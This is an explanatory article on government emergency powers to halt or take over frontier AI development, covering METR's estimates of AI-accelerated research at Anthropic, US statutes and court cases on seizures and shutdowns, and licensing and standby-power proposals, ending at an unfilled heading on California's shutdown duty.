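# Government emergency powers to halt or take over frontier AI development

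## What a government halt order would have to do

A halt order is a binding government order to stop or restrict the training, internal use or deployment of an AI model. A government would most likely issue one to a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, because a project was improving faster than anyone, including the developer, could check it for danger. It might also take over the project and run it. No single body of law covers halts and takeovers. Officials might use wartime production statutes or export controls, which legislators wrote for other purposes, or the 2026 bills and orders written for AI. The United States matters most because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American companies, but the EU, the UK and China have their own powers.

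### How a model comes about, and where it runs

A frontier model starts with a training run, a computation that lasts weeks or months on many chips. The model repeatedly predicts what comes next in text or other data, and the training software adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, to make the predictions slightly better. Later stages reward the model for solving problems or behaving as its developer wants. Once training ends, the weights are, for practical purposes, the model. They are stored in files that the developer can copy, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware. Developers also save the weights at intervals during the run so that a crash doesn't erase months of work. An interrupted run therefore leaves a working model, though it performs less well than the finished one would have.

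Running a trained model to get outputs is called inference. One copy needs far fewer chips than the training run did, and much of the same hardware can do both jobs, so a developer that has just finished training can use the cluster to run many copies at once. Training and inference also overlap. When a developer trains a model by rewarding it for solving problems, much of the computation is inference, because the model has to attempt the problems.

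Customers see only deployment, the point at which the developer offers the model to them. Before that, and sometimes instead of it, comes internal use: the company's own staff and software use the model inside the company, including for AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies hold unreleased models more powerful than the public ones, and who puts the computing power they can throw at their own AI use at something like 10,000 times what an ordinary user gets. (The figure is offhand, but the direction is surely right.)

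A developer has decent reasons to keep its best model for internal use. Serving customers takes up chips that could be running experiments, and a release lets competitors study the model's outputs. If the model is very good at AI research, its most valuable use may be building the next model. A government that waits for a product launch before acting could miss several generations of models.

### AI doing AI research

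Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that produces its more capable successors, with little or no human input. This could drive an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability in which each better model does better research and so produces a still better model sooner. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study, notes that some economic models predict many years' worth of progress at the current rate within months.

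The best outside evidence on how far this had gone by late 2026 comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR placed the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, ending on October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and went through internal data on benchmark scores, the amount of computation used in training, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

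That estimate relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025 the index has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4, and Bot Mutiny relays two explanations that METR offers for the gap: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. The result depends heavily on unreleased models, and Mowshowitz concedes that anyone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from a single jump.

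METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI itself, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), and its researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Outsiders can't check the reasoning, because METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the ground that it could help other developers go faster.

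Doubling the overall pace takes much more than doubling research effort. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. Capability grows through more training compute and better methods. If each used to supply half of the growth, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra's own range, allowing for uncertainty, is two to three times. Better methods come from researchers' labour and from experiments, which need chips. In a simple model where labour and experiments count equally, and the chips for experiments grow no faster than before, labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, which brings the estimate to around ten times.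 Anthropic staff informally reported their own gain as about twelve times.

Cotra argues that if the effect compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Considerably more evidence supports the doubling than the extrapolation. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica notes that nobody knows how well that evidence carries over to messier work.

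Anthropic has its own threshold for this in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its published rules for handling catastrophic risks. As Cotra summarises it, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must be a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its public August risk report that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. Anthropic was less sure in a confidential version, which METR also read, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), and METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of July 15 was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning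 threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met that threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

A compulsory stop would have to come from a government. Under Anthropic's current policy, a model's reaching the threshold does not halt its training. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes an earlier version, under which the company would have stopped training a model that reached a set threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Anthropic dropped that pledge, and one executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

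Other developers report a different picture. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the October safety report on a Google DeepMind model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that humans remain involved even where AI has taken over parts of the work. AI writes over 75% of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still need repeated human guidance or contributions, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In an interview published on November 29, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities. This may be compatible with the October report, because Kavukcuoglu seems to have meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which falls well short of research with little or no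 human input. Or the lab's view may have changed in the six weeks between the two. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), dated November 18, reports that coding agents are speeding up research there too, though unevenly.

All of these measurements start from the developers' own records. METR had access because Anthropic granted it, and Anthropic then decided which findings became public. Any law that made "dangerous acceleration" its trigger (the event or finding required before an emergency power may be used) would need a way to obtain those records, and would have to account for good-faith estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9.

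### What a state could order

The idea of an AI "kill switch" had become popular by the autumn of 2026. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, cite a poll in which half of US adults wanted development paused, and complain that lawmakers have left unclear who would pull the switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. A phrase like "shut it down" is least clear about what would be shut off, because a state could do at least six different things.

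An imaginary developer has three models. It sells the first to the public. The second is stronger and runs only inside the company, where thousands of copies write code and carry out experiments. The third is halfway through training at another site.

| Government action | What it stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Stop training | The third model's run | The in-house copies, which go on finding better methods; the half-trained weights also remain usable |
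| Stop internal use | The in-house research copies | The training run and the public product |
| Stop deployment | The public product | All the research, now with more chips to spare |
| Cut power or chips | Computation at the sites the government cuts off | Any copy of the weights on hardware elsewhere |
| Revoke a permission | The one activity that needed the permission | Everything that never needed it |
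| Take over the project | The company's control | The project itself, under the government's direction |

An order to stop deployment is the easiest to check, since any customer can tell whether the product is gone, but it does the least about the project that would worry a government most. In the example, it even helps that project. An order to stop internal use would target something closer to the source of the acceleration, but an inspector would need access inside the company to verify compliance.

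A government can cut off computing power by blocking new chip deliveries or by switching off a data centre. Blocking deliveries leaves the developer with the chips it has and slows its growth. Switching off a data centre immediately stops all computation there, including any services it runs for hospitals or banks. A government can also revoke a permission or suddenly require one, as the US export-control order of June 2026 did. This appeals to officials because the legal powers often exist already, but it affects only the activities that the permission covers. A takeover, meaning control through ownership, seizure, or contracts and directives that leave the company formally private, need not slow development, and a government might take over a project in order to keep it going.

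A serious halt would probably combine several of these measures, and carrying it out safely is also a technical problem. Each measure needs its own legal basis, since a power to block exports gives no authority over a domestic training run.

### The legal vocabulary

Executive officials can get the power to issue a halt order from a statute or directly from the constitution. A statutory power comes with terms that specify who may act, against whom, and under what conditions, and a company can fight the order by arguing that it falls outside those terms. Old statutes leave room for this argument, because judges have to decide whether a word like "production" or "export" covers something done to a file of numbers. A legislature can also pass a statute for this purpose in advance, called standby legislation, which officials use only if a stated condition is met. An inherent power is one that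 the executive claims from the constitution without a statute. US presidents base such claims on the Constitution's grant of executive power and on their role as commander in chief. A company would respond that the power doesn't exist or that Congress has ruled it out.

Laws also differ in when a court reviews an order. Some require the government to show a judge its evidence and ask for the order. Others let an official issue an order that binds at once, and the company can then sue to overturn it and may ask the court to suspend it during the case. Review beforehand protects a company from a mistaken or malicious order, but a project that improves in weeks could advance substantially while a court takes months to decide. With review afterwards, a company that wins after half a year may have permanently lost its lead. Judges can reduce these delays by issuing temporary orders within hours,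 sometimes after hearing only one side, but they would have hardly any time to read the technical evidence.

The last issue is compensation. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property "for public use, without just compensation". Courts generally require payment when officials take possession of property, but usually not when officials only restrict its use, unless the restriction destroys nearly all of the property's value. The government is therefore more likely to owe compensation for seizing weights or data centres than for a temporary halt. Owners can sue for payment after a taking, but normally can't use their right to payment to block it. Courts usually set the sum at what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Unreleased frontier weights have no open market to set that price, and a government finding that a model is too dangerous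 to run would presumably lower it.

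## Emergency powers made before AI, 1917–2022

Before 2023 Congress had passed no law about stopping an AI model. A president who wanted to stop one would have had to use powers that Congress wrote for enemy property, radio stations and patents. Several of these powers date from the First World War. This leaves aside the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defense. To test how far the other powers reach, suppose an American company is training a model at a data centre it owns in Texas. It has no government contract for the work and is breaking no law. It refuses a request to stop, and the president orders it to stop anyway.

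### Acting without a statute

In April 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union announced a strike, and President Harry Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The government argued that a stoppage would be a national catastrophe. In *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the seizure. Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion held that the power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither provided it. It also held that Truman's role as commander in chief did not allow him to take private property at home to settle a labour dispute.

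Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, which sorted presidential acts by what Congress had done about the subject. If Congress has authorised the act, the president's power is at its greatest. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president is in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend more on events than on legal theory. If the act goes against the expressed or implied will of Congress, the president's power is at its lowest, and a court can uphold the act only by finding that Congress has no say in the matter.

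Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group. Congress had already provided ways to deal with strikes; Justice Harold Burton, who also concurred, counted at least two. One was the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947, under which Truman could have had the strikers sent back to work for eighty days. According to the educational site Teaching American History, Truman didn't want to use it because Congress had passed it over his veto and many people saw it as hostile to labour. While writing that law, Congress had also considered letting presidents seize plants but decided against it.

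The Texas order could be treated as a twilight case, because Congress had said nothing about training runs. The company would answer that Congress had addressed economic emergencies in general in 1977, when it limited the president's main peacetime emergency power over the economy to threats from abroad. A court could read that limit as denying the president the same power over purely domestic business. The government has a decent reply in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). The Supreme Court found that the 1977 law did not authorise the president to suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran, but it upheld the suspension anyway, partly because Congress had long accepted presidential settlements of such claims. However, presidents have no comparable history of halting private research on their own authority.

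An order lasting a few days would be more likely to survive in court if, for example, a model was attacking the power grid at the time. Since the Civil War, courts have accepted that a president may respond to a sudden attack without waiting for Congress. A training run that might produce a dangerous model some weeks later is very different from a sudden attack.

### Paying for a seizure or a stop

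If the order is lawful, the company may still want compensation. Two cases about mines show how courts distinguish taking possession of property from restricting its use. *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) arose from Roosevelt's seizure of coal mines in May 1943 to avert a strike. Government control was light, and company managers stayed on as government agents. They flew the American flag and put up signs declaring the mines United States property. The owners had the mines back by October. The Supreme Court nevertheless found a real taking, and the company recovered $2,241.26, the part of its operating loss that the lower court attributed to government control.

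*United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) concerned only an order to stop work. During the Second World War, the government closed gold mines it considered inessential, hoping the miners would move to mining copper and other metals the military needed. The owners sought compensation and got none, because the government had neither occupied nor used the mines.

The Texas order resembles the closure of the gold mines. If officials took control of the cluster instead, *Pewee Coal* suggests that the government would have to pay, even if the company's own engineers kept working there. The government usually owes rent for a temporary taking, and chips have a rental market. At an assumed $2 an hour each, 100,000 chips would cost the government about $144 million for thirty days.

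### Declaring an emergency

Presidents usually avoid the argument about inherent power by citing a statute, and many of the useful statutes apply only in a declared emergency. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets the procedure. The president proclaims the emergency, informs Congress and specifies which statutory powers the government will use. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. The Act itself confers no power to halt anything, and Congress did not define "national emergency" in it, as LawAI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* points out. (LawAI is a legal research institute, and its 2024 memo goes through the older powers one by one.)

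Ending an emergency is much harder than declaring one. Congress can end one by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution, so opponents in practice need a two-thirds vote in both houses. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. Trump vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued.

Declaring an emergency would therefore be the easy step in the Texas case. The president would still need a statute that covers the training run, and would probably turn first to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. By LawAI's count, IEEPA was the only or main statute behind 65 of the 71 emergencies that presidents had declared under the 1976 Act.

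IEEPA grew out of the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which presidents had gradually stretched to cover peacetime economic policy. A House committee complained in 1977 that presidents had turned one section into "something quite different from what was envisioned in 1917". Congress therefore limited IEEPA to unusual and extraordinary threats that come wholly or largely from outside the United States. Once the president has declared such a threat, IEEPA grants broad powers, including the power to prohibit the use of property in which a foreign country or foreign national has some interest. An order to stop using a cluster would fit that wording well, provided there was such a foreign interest in the cluster.

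Government lawyers would look for a foreign interest in the Texas cluster, and might well find a foreign lender with a claim on the chips or a sovereign wealth fund among the shareholders. Courts have interpreted "foreign interest" broadly before. In December 2001 the Treasury froze the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity, while it investigated possible links to terrorism. A federal appeals court held the following year that American incorporation did not protect the charity, because foreigners stood to benefit from its money. Those foreigners had a much stronger connection to the charity's money than a minority shareholder has to a company's servers.

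The requirement of a foreign threat is also a problem. The president could point to foreign spies who might steal the finished weights, and judges rarely second-guess the finding of an emergency. But IEEPA powers are for dealing with the foreign threat that the president has declared. If officials are really worried because the model in Texas is improving faster than anyone can check, the threat is domestic.

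IEEPA works better when the developer is foreign. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on it for a rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024. The rule would have required American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report any of those customers' training runs that could produce models useful for cyberattacks. Trump rescinded the order in 2025.

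Congress also exempted personal communications from IEEPA, along with the import and export of "information or informational materials". Two federal courts relied on these exemptions in 2020 when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok. Model weights are arguably information too, though LawAI treats the question as open. The exemption would matter a great deal if the president tried to stop a company from sending its weights abroad. It would help less if the company only wanted to keep training in Texas, because that involves no import or export.

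### The tariff ruling and major questions

In 2024, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, and Governing for Impact, an advocacy group, suggested that the White House could use IEEPA and the Communications Act against an AI system that posed an emergency threat (Axios, 2024). Using existing powers this way has looked riskier since the Supreme Court's tariff decision of February 20, 2026, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*.

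Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then imposed duties on imports from nearly every country, which at one point reached 145% on most Chinese goods. The government argued that IEEPA authorized the duties because it lets the president "regulate ... importation". Six justices rejected this argument. None of the nine verbs IEEPA uses to list the president's powers means to tax, and the government could not name any statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax.

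On a narrow reading, the ruling doesn't undermine the Texas order. The majority contrasted tariffs with powers that IEEPA does grant, such as blocking imports and prohibiting transactions, and a halt order is a prohibition. But the majority also described these powers as ways of sanctioning foreign actors or "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", and a company training a model in Texas doesn't obviously fit that description.

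Three of the six, Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, also applied the major questions doctrine, which requires officials who claim a power of vast economic or political significance to show that Congress clearly granted it. The Court had used this reasoning to block a workplace vaccine mandate covering 84 million Americans in 2022 and the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt in 2023. The government argued that emergency statutes should be exempt because Congress writes them broadly, since nobody can foresee what an emergency will require. Roberts rejected the exemption and quoted Jackson's warning in the steel case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies".

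Only three justices signed that passage, so it isn't a binding holding. Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought ordinary interpretation was enough. The other three dissented, and the main dissent, by Justice Brett Kavanaugh, proposed an exception to the doctrine for foreign affairs.

The justices might divide quite differently over a domestic halt order. The dissenters, who voted to uphold the tariffs, had applied the doctrine in earlier cases, and their foreign-affairs exception would be hard to invoke for a data centre in Texas, so a president could lose their votes. A president could also gain the votes of Kagan and Sotomayor, who voted against the tariffs but, as Gorsuch pointed out at length, have often read broad statutes generously when an agency was dealing with a serious danger such as a pandemic.

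Much would depend on whether stopping one training run counts as a major question. The government would argue that an order stopping one company for a few weeks is nothing like the tariffs, which it had said would cut the national deficit by $4 trillion. The company would reply that the Court should consider the power being claimed, since a president could use it to stop every other training run too. The company's argument would be very strong if the order covered all frontier developers.

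*Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, May 2026) considers a related question, whether the president could force developers to submit new models for government testing. It quickly dismisses IEEPA and the Communications Act, because this use would stretch both statutes and courts would probably reject it. An order to stop one training run in a real emergency is closer to what Congress intended than a permanent testing programme, but it also does more damage to the company.

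A company that sued could wait a long time for a ruling. Truman's seizure lasted eight weeks, from the order on April 8 to the Supreme Court's decision on June 2. A court first ruled against the IEEPA tariffs in May 2025, but the lower courts paused their rulings (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and importers kept paying until the Supreme Court decided nearly nine months later.

### Section 706 of the Communications Act

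The closest thing to an off switch in the older laws is section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which lawyers often call section 606 after its number in the U.S. Code. It began as a power over radio. Woodrow Wilson put all American radio stations under the Navy during the First World War (Opderbeck, *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?*). Congress also let Wilson take over the telephone and telegraph systems, but that authority had lapsed by the time a congressional committee recommended a new power over wire communications in the Second World War. Congress added that power to section 706 in January 1942, and Roosevelt invoked it on March 6 (Roosevelt, 1942).

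According to the U.S. Code, the president can use the radio power after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public disaster or any "other national emergency", but can use the wire power only after proclaiming a "state or threat of war involving the United States". Under either power, the president may close a station or have a government department take control of it. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) criticizes the Act for having no definition of war or national emergency that would constrain a president.

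A runaway AI project would easily meet the trigger for the radio power, but a data centre is not a radio station. The radio power does extend to any device that emits electromagnetic radiation within a wide range of frequencies and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Congress added this in 1951 because an enemy might navigate by American transmitters. Computers emit such radiation, and LawAI suggests that the provision could arguably cover most of the servers and data centres used for AI. This is a heroic reading, since nobody steers an aircraft by a server rack, and LawAI itself thinks that presidents are unlikely to try it. (LawAI also calls the radio power unused, which overlooks Roosevelt's order of December 10, 1941 on the control of radio stations.)

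The wire power is more plausible. The definitions in the U.S. Code cover the transmission of "writing, signs, signals, pictures, and sounds" by cable, and all facilities "incidental to such transmission". Every data centre has fibre-optic links to the outside, and the chips inside exchange data constantly. The company would reply that its data centre exists to compute, and that sending data is incidental. It could add that the same definitions separate telecommunications, which carry information unchanged, from information services, which process it. A training run is hardly even an information service, because the company offers nothing to anyone during the run.

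The company probably has the stronger argument, and a 2010 Senate committee report quoted by Opderbeck supports it. The committee believed that the president could take over wire communications and shut down a network, but doubted that the president could give orders to a company outside the communications sector, such as a power plant. In defending its cybersecurity bill, the Senate Homeland Security Committee similarly said that the president could "arguably" shut down much of the country's communications, and that the bill would offer a more targeted alternative.

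Laura West argues that scholars were too quick to read section 706 as a "kill switch", and that current law is "wholly inadequate" for isolating computers during a massive cyberattack. *The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, a summary by Rep. Eshoo's office of a bill to limit the section 706 power, concedes that nobody can simply shut down a decentralised internet but still treats the power as dangerous.

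A president would be on safer legal ground closing the cables that serve the data centre. This would lock out remote staff and stop a training run spread across several sites. A run inside one building could continue, because the chips there communicate over the company's own wiring. Anyone else who relied on the same cables would also lose service.

The penalties are also out of date. A company that defied an order would face a fine of at most $5,000, or $20,000 if it meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Individuals can go to prison for up to a year, or up to twenty years with that intent, so executives might obey to avoid prison. Owners are entitled to compensation if the government uses or controls their facility, but Congress did not promise any if the government only closes it.

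### Keeping inventions secret

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which also descends from a 1917 law, lets the government suppress a technology directly. The Patent Office shows sensitive patent applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. The order lasts a year, and the government can renew it repeatedly. More than 5,000 such orders are in force. Most concern government-funded work, but in 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received one for a cipher device. The government withdrew the order after protests.

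This power applies only when someone files a patent application, and a frontier developer can avoid filing by keeping its best training methods as trade secrets. Even if the Texas company did file, a secrecy order would forbid it to disclose the method, but the company could still use it in its own data centre. Congress went much further with nuclear energy, which it made a government monopoly in 1946.

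### The First Amendment objection

Even if a statute authorised the president's order, the company could argue that the order violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The argument comes from a 1990s case about encryption. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in California, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, but export rules required a licence. Federal courts there held that source code is speech and that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, a restriction before publication that courts rarely allow. The appeals court later withdrew its 1999 ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing.

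Model weights are harder to describe as speech. LawAI notes that they are arguably just functional, because they control what a computer does and no human can read them. The company might answer that nobody can read the grooves of a record either. It could also argue that training a model creates information, which the Supreme Court treated as speech in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). The case for model outputs is easier to make, because people read them and have a right to receive information. Courts haven't settled this either. In a 2025 lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech.

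The government's best reply is that the Texas order restricts an activity, not expression. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court saw no First Amendment problem with closing an adult bookshop because of prostitution on the premises, since the closure had nothing to do with the books. The comparison works fairly well if the president's stated reason is that the model might break into other computers, but badly if the reason is the information people might get from it, such as how to make a pathogen. A court could then treat the order as a restriction on content and require the government to show that no narrower restriction would work.

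Stopping deployment would raise the objection more sharply, because users would lose a service they use to read and write, but the government could still win. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States, although about 170 million Americans used it. The justices accepted that the government was worried about China collecting those users' data, and that this concern did not depend on what anyone said on the app. But Congress had passed that law specifically to force a sale or a ban.

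## First proposals for AI licences and standby powers, 2023–2025

The idea that Congress should write a law for stopping AI projects reached a wide audience on May 16, 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate subcommittee. As a first step, Altman proposed a new agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities and could "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards", according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023). The law firm Pillsbury reported that senators of both parties, including Richard Durbin and Lindsey Graham, liked the idea. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

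In September the subcommittee's two leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a short framework for a law. Under it, only licensed companies could work on language models like GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, according to WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023). These companies would have to test models for potential harm before deployment and disclose problems afterwards. An independent oversight body would issue the licences and could audit the applicants.

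### What revoking a licence does

A licence requirement makes training illegal unless the government has permitted it. If the company in Texas had needed a licence for its training run, the president's lawyers would not have had to search old statutes for a power to stop it. The licensing agency would suspend the licence, and any further training would be illegal. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 normally requires an agency to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to correct the problem before suspending a licence, but it makes exceptions for wilful violations and for cases where public health, interest or safety requires faster action.

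Revoking a licence stops only the activities it covers, so a developer that needs a licence only to deploy its models could lose it and keep using them in-house. A project below the size threshold needs no licence, so revocation would not affect it.

Above all, the licensing requirement has to be in law before an emergency begins. In its memo on existing powers, LawAI judged that a serious licensing regime would almost certainly need new legislation, and Congress did not pass any. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the DPA to make developers report on their largest models, but did not require them to get permission.

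### Emergency stops in licensed industries

Regulators in aviation, nuclear power and banking already have both licensing and emergency powers. In the United States, an airliner needs federal certification, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground an entire type without a prior hearing if its head believes there is an emergency. On March 10, 2019, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, less than five months after another had crashed off Indonesia. The two crashes killed 346 people. China grounded the type the next day and the EU the day after, while the FAA maintained that it had no basis for doing so. On March 13, after satellite tracking data and evidence from the wreckage suggested that the two flights had gone wrong in similar ways, the acting administrator, Daniel Elwell, issued a grounding order that stayed in force for twenty months.

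The FAA could have acted much sooner. After the first crash, its own analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet would have about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each reactor. The commission or its senior staff can make an order effective at once if they find that public health, safety or interest requires it, or that a violation was wilful. The operator gets a hearing afterwards, and in the meantime can ask to have the order lifted on the ground that the NRC acted on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". In March 1987 the NRC learned that control-room staff at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping on duty. About a week later it ordered the owner to stop producing power there, although nothing had broken.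 The plant did not restart until 1989.

When a bank fails, the government takes it over. The state or federal regulator that chartered the bank closes it, usually because it is insolvent or can't pay its depositors, and appoints the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) as receiver, which gives the FDIC full control. On March 9, 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion. California's regulator closed the bank the next morning, and the FDIC had a successor bank open by the following Monday. Owners can challenge a closure in some ways, but federal law bars courts from restraining the FDIC while it acts as receiver.

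These regulators could move within days partly because they already knew the companies. The NRC keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and banks file detailed accounts every quarter. Banking law also sets a threshold for action. Once a bank's tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets, regulators normally have 90 days to put it into receivership or justify another course. Nobody had a comparable threshold for a dangerous AI model in 2023. Unlike an aviation regulator, an AI agency would also have to worry about copies, since a developer can easily duplicate a model's weights.

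### The 2024 model bill

In April 2024, the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, proposed the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, a complete model bill that any member of Congress could introduce. It included the first detailed chapter on emergency powers over AI.

The bill's ordinary rules already contained a sort of automatic halt, according to *RTFB*, Mowshowitz's section-by-section reading. Anyone training a model with at least 10^24 operations would have to test it every month and stop training if it scored 80% on any of the specified benchmarks. The model would then count as "high-concern", and the developer would need separate permits for the hardware, the training, the weights and the deployment. Separate permits would close most of the gaps that a single licence leaves. Randomly chosen panels of three would decide applications within sixty days.

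The bill's emergency powers were much blunter. The president could declare an emergency of up to a year over an AI-related national security risk. Only Congress could extend it, whereas a president can renew an ordinary national emergency alone. During the emergency, officials could suspend permits, stop any work on frontier AI, seize weights, restrict access to hardware or impose a general moratorium. They could also take any other action consistent with the Act that the agency's head thought necessary against an imminent major security risk. Anyone who ignored an emergency order and failed to take steps within their power to comply would commit a felony. Mowshowitz puts the prison terms for such felonies at ten to twenty-five years.

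To prepare for the major questions doctrine, the drafters also included a clause declaring that Congress intended to delegate authority to address these risks by every method in the Act. This is roughly the clear grant of power that three justices found missing in the tariff case two years later.

Neil Chilson, a policy analyst at the Abundance Institute, called the bill's emergency powers "dictatorial" in the Reason article *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. He wrote that the agency's administrator could shut down the whole frontier industry for six months without the president's approval, and that after a presidential declaration the administrator could seize and destroy hardware and software and have guards clear buildings. The bill's sponsors disputed the six-month figure. Green-Lowe (2024) replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the powers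 would lapse after two months without presidential approval, though this would still have let one appointed official stop every frontier project in the country until then.

The bill had no congressional sponsor when Chilson wrote about it. The Center for AI Policy's revised version, in *Model Legislation* (2025), would base permits on independent private audits and keep the emergency powers.

### Would anyone have known?

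An emergency power is of little use if nobody tells the president about the emergency. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined whether the federal government would find out in time and know what to do. They adapted scenario analysis, a planning method common in national security. For each threat, they wrote a plausible scenario, worked out how officials could detect the danger and respond, and listed what was missing. The method shows which officials would need what information, and when, but not how likely any of the scenarios is.

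In the first story, a company's current model has made its research two or three times faster, and the next model makes it ten times faster. The safety team asks for a pause, but the company's leaders refuse because a less careful competitor might catch up. Some employees want to warn the government but don't know whom to call. According to METR's 2026 findings, Anthropic is near the start of this story. In the second, the developer of a similar model decides to pause, and a foreign state then steals the model's weights, probably with an insider's help. In the third, a company publishes the weights of a model that can help design biological weapons, and within months someone finds a cheap way around its safeguards.

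Wasil and colleagues found gaps at every stage. Biden's order required developers to report the results of formal safety tests, but not dangerous abilities that an engineer noticed during development outside such tests. A junior official who received a warning might not know where to send it, and a senior official might not see why a model that is good at AI research is a security matter. Nobody had drawn up plans for how to respond.

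Their remedies included regular interviews with developers' staff, a hotline answered by trained staff, and inspectors based inside the companies, on the NRC's model. They also wanted a dedicated office, written triggers for action and regular drills. In the first scenario, they wanted the government to halt the model's development and secure its weights within 48 hours of detecting the warning signs. Their response plan cites no statute for that halt, a serious omission because the older powers fit so badly. For the other two scenarios, they recommended almost nothing but prevention, because no order can recall weights that have already spread.

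Sixteen months later, CNAS (2025), a report from a Washington security think tank, called the status quo "insufficient" and found that technical expertise was still concentrated in a few companies.

### California's "full shutdown" duty

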